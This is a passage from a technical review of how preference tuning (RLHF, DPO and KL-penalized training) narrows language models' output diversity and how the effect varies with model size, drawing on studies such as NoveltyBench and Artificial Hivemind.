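Kirk and colleagues conclude that diversity does not change much with size, apart from a slight decline in the SFT models. This fits the per-input results up to 2.7B. At 6.7B, however, the RLHF model had less than half the per-input diversity of the next smaller one, and EAD shows the same drop, from 0.16 to 0.07. Across-input diversity shows the opposite pattern, with the largest loss in the smallest model and none in the largest. The 6.7B model wrote nearly the same summary each time it saw a post, but its summaries of different posts were as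 varied as the SFT model's. Whether larger models lose more diversity in these data therefore depends on which kind is measured.

The per-input result at 6.7B may reflect how the learning rate was chosen rather than the model's size. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. For the smaller models, the researchers tried several rates and kept the best. For the two largest sizes, they often used only one to save computing time. Where they did compare learning rates, performance varied little, but they do not report whether diversity varied.

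The reward models for the three smallest sizes predicted human preferences with 48, 50 and 54 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The 125M model still lost 70 per cent of its per-input diversity when trained against a reward model about as accurate as guessing. Training hard towards any fixed score may therefore be enough to narrow a model's answers, whether or not the score reflects human taste. The small and large OPT models also differed in the quality of their reward models as well as in size, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

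## Why preference tuning narrows output, and what theory predicts for larger models

Reward training can narrow a model's output even when the reward model is no better than guessing, as it did with the smallest OPT model. The amount of narrowing depends on how much the scores differ between answers, and they can differ widely without reflecting anyone's preferences.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

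For one fixed prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty. RLHF looks for the distribution $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, write $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm. With the definitions

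$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers, $Z$ cancels:

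$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep their relative odds from the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones therefore removes the wrong ones and leaves the relative probabilities of the right ones unchanged. Tuning can narrow the model's choice among equally good answers only if their rewards differ, for example because the scores are biased, or if training misses the optimum.

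Because the reference model is usually the SFT model, the formula does not cover any diversity that SFT removed from the base model.

### Small reward differences and weak penalties

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that the exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than an equally likely rival becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. They conclude that this kind of training naturally reduces diversity, even when it works perfectly.

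A stronger penalty makes the effect much weaker. At $\beta=0.1$, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds by 2.7, and at $\beta=1$ by 1.1. The effect depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its reasoning is that an exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible under the reference model remains possible. The mathematics is correct in both papers, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will in practice never appear in a sample, so this guarantee does not preserve the diversity that users see.

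GX-Chen and colleagues also define diversity strictly, requiring all high-reward answers to have high probability. Suppose the reference model gives one of two equally good answers 15 times as often as the other. The optimally tuned model keeps those odds, so it is not diverse by their definition, even though it has lost no diversity relative to the reference model. Their argument therefore covers both diversity that preference tuning removes and diversity that the reference model never had.

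Weakening the penalty can increase diversity before reducing it. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to give an answer with reward 0.75 as one with reward 1.0. At $\beta=0.25$ the formula reduces this ratio to 2.5, and at $\beta=0.132$ the two answers are equally likely. At $\beta=0.05$ the higher-reward answer is 22 times as likely as the other. Over part of the range, a stronger penalty can therefore lower diversity, as Kirk and colleagues observed, but a strong enough penalty must return the model to the SFT model's diversity.

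Some methods swap the two distributions inside the KL divergence, because researchers often expect this "forward" version to spread probability over all the good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds here too, and a small $\beta$ again concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward.

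### Training that misses the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and any other output earned 0. They trained the model repeatedly at several values of $\beta$, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

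This is more narrowing than the formula predicts, unless the starting model's preference for 1 was already extreme. The optimum keeps the starting model's odds between 1 and 2, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it. Chance may partly explain this. Training reinforces the answers the model happens to sample, so a number that comes up more often early on is reinforced more.

On creative prompts, the same researchers found much less narrowing. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.01 distinct answers per prompt before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could be noise. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The researchers then tried a modified reward that gives good answers a bonus for being unlikely under the reference model, which cancels the reference odds. With this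 reward, the model averaged 4.14 distinct answers under the usual KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward KL penalty.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, offer a way to keep the two causes apart. They measure concentration by the collision probability $C(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)^2$, the chance that two independent answers are the same. If $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $p$ is the distribution of human answers, then on average over training runs

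$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)]-C(p)=\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)]-C(\pi^*)\big)+\big(C(\pi^*)-C(p)\big)$$

The first bracket is the error from limited data and imperfect training. More data can shrink it if the model is large enough and the training procedure works. The second bracket is the difference between the optimum and human variety, and more data does not reduce it. Skobelev and colleagues did not measure these two quantities for preference-tuned models.

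### Disagreement among raters

Two answers can receive different rewards because raters disagree about which is better. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the reference model gives the two equally often. At $\beta=1$, the tuned model gives A 70 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the 7:3 odds to the tenth power. This makes A about 4,800 times as likely as B, so the 30 per cent of raters who prefer B would almost never see it.

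In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse and attribute it to the KL penalty. For example, at $\beta=1$, if the reference model gives A 90 per cent of the time instead of half, the tuned model favours A by 21 to 1, and B's share falls below 5 per cent although 30 per cent of raters prefer it. The penalty pulls the result towards the reference model, whose probabilities do not depend on the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues propose a different regularizer, designed to make the model's probabilities match those preferences.

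*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the average-reward term, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. The formula is consistent with both explanations, because maximizing average reward pushes the model towards the highest-reward answer as $\beta$ shrinks, while the KL penalty determines which answers start with an advantage.

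Preference collapse is a fault only where the model should match the proportions of raters' preferences. That goal is plausible for questions of taste or values, but if 30 per cent of raters prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the model should not give that answer 30 per cent of the time. The argument also applies only when raters favour one output over another. If they split evenly between two stories, the rewards are equal and the formula does not change the stories' relative odds.

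### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do lean one way even between equally good answers, because people favour familiar text. The researchers cite findings from psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. They call the resulting tendency typicality bias and use a base model's log-probability as the measure of how typical a text is:

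$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so training raises the reference probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. Whenever $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is above 1, and training shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

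For example, suppose four equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 3. Their cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so the tuned probabilities are 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The effective number of answers, computed from the entropy, falls from about 3.6 to 2.4. Sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect.

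*Verbalized Sampling* draws its main evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores and tests whether raters scored the more typical answer as more helpful. It estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 using the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. Across all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

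Part of the estimated bias may be a justified preference for good writing, since a clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct.

The estimates also do not convert directly into a power such as the 3 in the example, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.003 in the formula, which gives a power of only 1.03 at $\beta=0.1$. The effect can still be large, because long answers differ widely in total log-probability. By the Llama estimate, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical gets 0.35 more reward, which multiplies its odds by about 33 at $\beta=0.1$.

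### How DPO differs in practice

DPO starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}},\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

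If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons cover all possible answers, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Real datasets cover few answers and often contain only one judgment per pair. When one answer in a pair wins every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the loss sets no finite limit on the odds. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

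The loss also depends only on the two answers in the pair. Suppose raters preferred the first of the four answers in the earlier example, which had a probability of 0.4, to the second, which had 0.3. Training could lower these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.02 and still reduce the loss, because the odds between them would rise from 1.3 to 17.5. The other two answers, which nobody compared, would then share the remaining 0.63. Karouzos and colleagues cite research on such shifts towards unintended answers, and on an imbalance in DPO's updates that suppresses rejected answers. DPO can therefore widen or narrow a model's range of answers depending on the data and the starting model, and it did both on Olmo 3's Instruct path.

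### Competing predictions for larger models

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters, so model size can affect output diversity only through the reference distribution, the rewards, $\beta$, or how closely training approaches the optimum. For each of these, reasonable assumptions can lead to opposite predictions about the effect of size.

One prediction is that larger models lose more diversity because they fit the post-training data more closely. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, make this argument about SFT. They describe the answers in a fine-tuning dataset as

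$$P^*(y\mid x)=\int R^*(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z)\,dz$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $R^*$ is the mix of meanings $z$ in the data, and $Q^*$ is the way the data put each meaning into words. Developers want the model to learn $Q^*$, but SFT teaches it $R^*$ as well. If the data contain only a few kinds of story, a model that fits them closely will write only those kinds. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, closer fit did go with lower diversity. The argument can also explain how wording becomes richer while meaning narrows, since $Q^*$ can be varied when $R^*$ is not.

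This prediction depends on the data being narrow. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities (the chance that two samples are identical) of a model $q$ and its target $p$ differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, so a model that fits varied data closely enough must produce varied output. They also fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of up to 4B parameters on people's answers to opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people from the same demographic group gave the same answer. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10 per cent of the human rate. Fine-tuning on varied data can therefore restore diversity if the fit is close, although they tested this only with SFT.

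If a larger reward model gives different scores to answers that a small one scores alike, preference tuning with the larger model would narrow the tuned model's output more, unless noise made the small model's scores vary just as much.

Larger base models may also start from a broader distribution. Whether they then lose more or less diversity than smaller models depends on what makes the distribution broader. The table applies the power of 3 from the typicality example to four possible base models, assuming that SFT leaves their distributions unchanged.

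| Base distribution | Effective answers before | Effective answers after | Diversity gap | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 32% |
| The same four, equally likely | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Each of the original four split into two equally likely answers | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 32% |
| The original four scaled down to make room for ten rare answers at 0.01 each | 5.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 56% |

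If a larger model spreads its probability more evenly across answers than a smaller one, it loses less diversity in preference tuning. If it has twice as many answers in the same proportions, it loses twice as much diversity in absolute terms but the same share, so it remains more varied than the smaller model after tuning. If its extra diversity comes from rare answers, tuning removes nearly all of that extra diversity.

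Larger models may also need to move less from the reference model to get the same reward. Suppose acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and all others 0, and that a small reference model gives acceptable answers 20 per cent of the time and a large one 60 per cent. To give only acceptable answers, the small model has to move by a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.6 nats, and the large one by at least $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.5 nats. The large model may therefore lose less diversity, but the difference is in the variety of unacceptable answers, since neither model needs to lose any variety among acceptable ones.

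Training at a fixed $\beta$ also does not stop when a larger model reaches the same reward as a smaller one. If the reward still distinguishes between acceptable answers, the optimum favours the highest-scoring ones just as strongly in a large model as in a small one. Larger models would lose less diversity only if rewards levelled off once an answer was acceptable, or if developers stopped training the larger models earlier.

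Typicality bias could also change with model size, because $\alpha$ describes how strongly rewards follow the reference model's probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models, tested on four preference datasets, gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability 52 to 62 per cent of the time. The rates were generally higher in the larger models, although the 4B Qwen3 model had the highest rates on two of the datasets. If larger models' probabilities agree more closely with preferences, tuning could sharpen them more. But the agreement rate does not measure $\alpha$, and a larger model may simply be better at assigning high probability to good answers.

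A developer's choice of $\beta$ can create a size trend by itself. If the eight-answer model in the table gets half the $\beta$ of the four-answer model, its power rises from 3 to 5. It then keeps 3.6 effective answers instead of 4.9, a loss of 49 per cent compared with the smaller model's 32 per cent. The lower $\beta$ alone causes this difference in relative loss, though it would look like an effect of model size.

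## Surveys of released aligned models of different sizes

Most of the evidence on size comes from surveys of assistants that companies have released. These surveys are simple to run, because the researcher sends every model the same prompts and compares the answers. But each developer chose the training data, the method and the strength of any KL penalty, and may have chosen differently for each size.

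### How NoveltyBench counts distinct answers

Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench from two sets of prompts. They wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices (such as rolling a 20-sided die), factual questions with many correct answers (such as naming an African capital), creative writing, and opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-4o to select requests that allow several good answers, and its classifications matched their own on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked by hand.

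The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers to train the classifier that decides whether two answers are equivalent, and another 100 to test it. Their main text reports an accuracy of 79 per cent and an appendix reports 71 per cent, both with an F1 score of 0.811. (F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are real with the share of real matches that the classifier finds.) The 79 per cent figure is probably right, because an F1 score of 0.811 is possible with 21 errors on 100 pairs but not with 29.

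The program compares each new answer with one random answer from every existing class and puts it in the first class that matches, or in a new class if none does. Because one answer can go through several comparisons, classifier errors accumulate. If the classifier were wrong one time in five, independently each time, a model that always repeated itself would average 2.0 classes in ten answers instead of 1, and a model that never repeated itself would average 5.5 instead of 10. The actual scores run from 1.76 to 6.74, so the errors don't follow this pattern exactly, but random errors like these make models look more alike than they are. Classifier errors could create a false size trend only if they differed between small and large models, for instance because the classifier treated incoherent answers as new ones.

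For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than eight samples from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Asked for the best car of 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five samples shown in the paper. All eight people came from the same university, so a broader group would probably have varied more. But the baseline compares a group of people with one model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single person asked the same question eight times would probably name the same car each time.

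### Distinct answers and utility by size

The table gives the results for the open model families and for GPT-4o, with the smallest model of each family first.

| Family | Model | Distinct answers (of 10) | Utility (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| | 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| | 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| | 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| | 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
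| | 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| | 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Command R | R7B | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| | R | 2.68 | 2.98 |
| | R+ | 2.79 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| | GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |

In all three open families, the smallest model gave the largest number of distinct answers, but Gemma 2 was the only family where the number fell with each increase in model size. Llama's number rose slightly from 3B to 8B and more clearly from 70B to 405B, and Command R+ gave slightly more distinct answers than Command R. GPT-4o gave more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini, against the general trend.

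The remaining models came from Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Flash averaged 2.83 and 2.81 distinct answers, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 2.25. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.85. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 1.94, the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, and the older Claude 3 Opus 2.04.

The utility score combines diversity with quality. It assumes that a user reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$, called the user's patience:

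$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,n_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p^{i-1}}{1+p+p^2+\cdots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$ among $k$ answers, $u_i$ is its quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer belongs to a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8, so the first of ten answers carries 22 per cent of the weight and the tenth 3 per cent. Ten copies of a perfect answer would score 2.2, while ten different perfect answers would score 10.

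Utility is less strongly related to model size than the number of distinct answers is. In the Gemma 2 family, the 2B model scored highest on both. Llama 3.2 1B gave 2.7 times as many distinct answers as Llama 3.3 70B but had slightly lower utility, so its individual answers must have been much worse. The 8B model had the highest utility among the Llama models. When Zhang and colleagues set patience to zero, so that only the first answer counted, the larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. As patience increased, the larger models lost utility faster.

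Utility comparisons between families need some caution because the quality scores came from a reward model built from Gemma 2 27B. The three Gemma 2 models had the highest utility of all 20 models, but this may simply be because the reward model gives higher scores to answers in Gemma's style.

### Similarity of repeated answers in more than 70 models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models, including one family with eight sizes. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended WildChat prompts, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and measured the average cosine similarity between answers with an OpenAI embedding model. Among the 25 models they chose as the largest or strongest of their families, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of prompts. Across the full list, which includes many small models, the figure was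 70 per cent.

The table gives distances, calculated as 1 minus their similarities, so higher numbers mean more varied answers. It lists releases of the same family separately.

| Release | Mean pairwise distance by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.254; 3B: 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.193; 70B: 0.177; 405B: 0.143 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B: 0.129 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.190; 9B: 0.170; 27B: 0.163 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B: 0.348; 1.5B: 0.280; 72B: 0.152 |
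| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.323; 1.5B: 0.271; 3B: 0.208; 7B: 0.173; 14B: 0.163; 32B: 0.143; 72B: 0.137 |

Within each of these releases, answers became less varied with each increase in model size. This may explain the two exceptions among the Llama models in NoveltyBench, since both compare models from different releases. The 405B model gave more varied answers than the 70B model from Llama 3.3, but less varied answers than the 70B model from its own release.

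The choice of release mattered about as much as a fifty-fold difference in size. Llama 3.3 70B had a distance 27 per cent lower than Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same number of parameters. Within Llama 3.1, the 405B model had a distance 26 per cent lower than the 8B model.

Most of the decline also happens among small models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the distance fell by 0.150 between 0.5B and 7B and by only 0.036 between 7B and 72B. Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to the Llama 3.1 base models, shows a similarly small difference above 8B. Average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 63 per cent of prompts at 8B and 67 per cent at 70B. For OLMo 2, the figure was 68 per cent at both 7B and 13B.

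Qwen3 does not follow the trend. The share of prompts with an average similarity above 0.9 rose from 13 per cent at 0.6B to 56 per cent at 8B, then fell to 52 per cent at 14B and 40 per cent at 32B. In the older Qwen1.5 family, the same share rose from zero at 0.5B to 50 per cent at 72B and was still 48 per cent at 110B.

The two surveys rank models in much the same order, though they use different measures. Eight open models appear in both, five from the Llama family and three from Gemma 2, and the rank correlation between the two surveys' scores for these models is 0.88. Some of this agreement may arise because both surveys drew heavily on WildChat for prompts.

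Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different models. An answer from Llama 3.1 405B and one from Llama 3.3 70B had an average similarity of 0.818, compared with 0.823 for two answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Asking two large Llama models therefore gives a user little more variety than asking the same model twice.

### How much of the similarity is repetition

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that high similarity does not always mean a model has repeated itself. Jiang and colleagues noted for reference that answers to unrelated prompts have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far above that range even if they have nothing else in common.

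For a better comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from 43 of the open models, shared by the original researchers. They identified pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labelling, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

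The correction changes how to read the results for the smallest models, although the order of the models stays the same. Similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 correspond to distances of 0.28 to 0.30. The average distance was 0.32 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.35 for Qwen2 0.5B, so their answers to the same prompt were further apart than answers with different ideas usually are. Incoherent or off-topic answers could explain this. The comparison is approximate because the two studies averaged over different prompts and pairs, but part of the steep decline between 0.5B and 3B may come from better answers rather than fewer ideas.

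Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers of 25 models formed two visible clusters, one around time as a river and one around time as a weaver. In the 43-model set, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, with many rarer metaphors making up the rest. The answers are very concentrated under either description. But the river is an old and common human metaphor, and neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a pilot but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

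### Different story prompts and the Qwen2.5 family

Guo and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5 at sizes from 0.5B to 32B and found no general decline in diversity. They generated one story for each prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured how much the stories differed from one another. Lexical diversity rose consistently with size and semantic diversity stayed flat. Structural diversity rose up to 7B and then declined.

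In Jiang and colleagues' data, the semantic distance between repeated answers fell by 56 per cent over the same range of sizes. Both results can be right, because Guo and colleagues measured across-input diversity. The 6.7B OPT model also kept its across-input diversity while losing most of its per-input diversity.

Semantic diversity across prompts also leaves little room for a size effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the story prompts scored 44.2 and the stories people wrote for them scored 44.9. The six tuned models that Guo and colleagues compared, of roughly 7B to 12B parameters, scored between 41.9 and 43.9. The prompts supply most of the variety in subject matter, whichever model responds. Structural diversity has more room to vary, since human stories scored 65.4 and the six models scored between 52.6 and 58.1. The decline in structural diversity above 7B may therefore matter more than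 the flat semantic result.

The rise in lexical diversity could reflect knowledge of more words. Guo and colleagues found that the two models with the least pretraining text, Falcon and OLMo, consistently used a narrower vocabulary than the others. A larger model could gain vocabulary in a similar way and still repeat the same idea each time it gets the same prompt.

### Comparison with human variety

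A model's answers can also be more varied than people's. Before fine-tuning their four small models, Skobelev and colleagues compared them with respondents to the US General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Two of the models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, date from 2026. The researchers prompted each model to answer survey questions as a member of a specified demographic group and recorded the probability of each listed option.

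The table shows each model's collision ratio, the chance that two of its answers agree divided by the chance that two people from the same group agree.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |

The larger Qwen3.5 model repeated itself more than the smaller one on all three surveys, which matches the trend in the earlier Qwen families. The difference between families was larger. Gemma 2 2B repeated itself about twice as often as Qwen3.5-2B, which is about the same size. The two Gemma models come from different generations, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to size.

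Qwen3.5-2B's ratios close to 1 mean that its answers were about as varied as people's, but it still gave a different mix of answers. For every model and survey, the median total variation distance between the model's answers and the human ones was at least 0.32, so typically about a third or more of the probability would have to move to other options to match the human distribution.

Skobelev and colleagues drew 32 programs per programming problem from each model and compared their structural variety with that of human solutions. Programs from both Qwen models were more varied than the human ones, while programs from both Gemma models were less varied, with median ratios of model to human variety ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. All the human programs had passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as valid Python, so some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may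 come from programs that do not work. One model produced so few valid programs that its median covers only 986 of the 2,647 problems.

Evidence on recent large models is even less informative about size. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, newer than those in *Artificial Hivemind*, for metaphors about twelve topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier results. However, the prompts were much narrower in range, so the score cannot show whether newer models give more or less varied answers.

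### Other differences between released models

Developers can change a model's diversity considerably without changing its name. Jiang and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4o, released in May, August and November 2024, and the average distance between answers was 0.145, 0.139 and 0.118. GPT-4o mini scored 0.117, so it was clearly less varied than the May version but practically equal to the November version. A survey that included only one version of GPT-4o could therefore show either a clear difference between the two models or almost none.

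Companies also don't publish the sizes of their closed models. GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, and the names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus suggest an order of size within one Claude generation, but nobody outside the companies can plot these models by parameter count. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only the Llama and Gemma models when they examined how size affects utility.

Developers trained some small models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions or answers. Google distilled the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models but not the 27B one, and Meta used larger Llama 3.1 models to train the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models. If a small model also learns to repeat the answers that the larger model repeats, distillation will hide part of a size effect. Distillation can also create a trend of its own when only some sizes go through it. Alibaba post-trained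 the Qwen3 models up to 14B mainly by distillation but used reinforcement learning for the 32B model, which might explain why the 32B model repeated itself less than the 14B one.

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision, can also affect output diversity. Researchers often use it to save memory when running large models. When Guo and colleagues quantized the Qwen2.5 models to 4 bits per parameter, semantic diversity did not change, but lexical and structural diversity fell. Lexical diversity fell more in small models, and structural diversity fell more in large ones. Researchers who quantized only the largest models in a survey could therefore mistake part of this loss for an effect of size.

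Even with identical recipes and settings, the share of its diversity that each model lost would remain unknown, because NoveltyBench did not test the base models. If the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 27B had both averaged 8 distinct answers, the small model would have lost 29 per cent of its diversity and the large one 62 per cent. If they had averaged 9 and 4.8, both would have lost 37 per cent.

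## Base and aligned versions compared at several sizes

Several developers release both base and aligned models at multiple sizes, so researchers can measure the loss of diversity at each size without training a model. As in the surveys, though, a developer's training recipe may differ from one size to the next.

### Stories from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3

Springer and colleagues compared released pairs of base and aligned models from two families, Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 3B, 14B and 72B, and Llama 3 at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The base models continued the words "Once upon a time", while the aligned models were asked to write a story beginning with them. The default settings were temperature 1, no top-p cut-off and at most 512 tokens.

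Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then described each story with one word for each of eight attributes: a summary, the main character's name, the location, the genre, the narrative structure, the cultural context, the style of worldbuilding and the dominant imagery. For each attribute $c$, the researchers computed the entropy $H(p_c)$ of the labels, and then took the average:

$$H_{\text{semantic}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{c}H(p_c)$$

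A model that gave every hero a new name but set every story in a village would score high on name diversity and zero on location diversity.

In both families, the larger base models wrote more varied stories and the larger aligned models wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them, but the opposite trends are enough to show that both the diversity gap between base and aligned models and the relative loss grow with size. The large aligned models' repetitiveness on this task therefore did not come from their base models.

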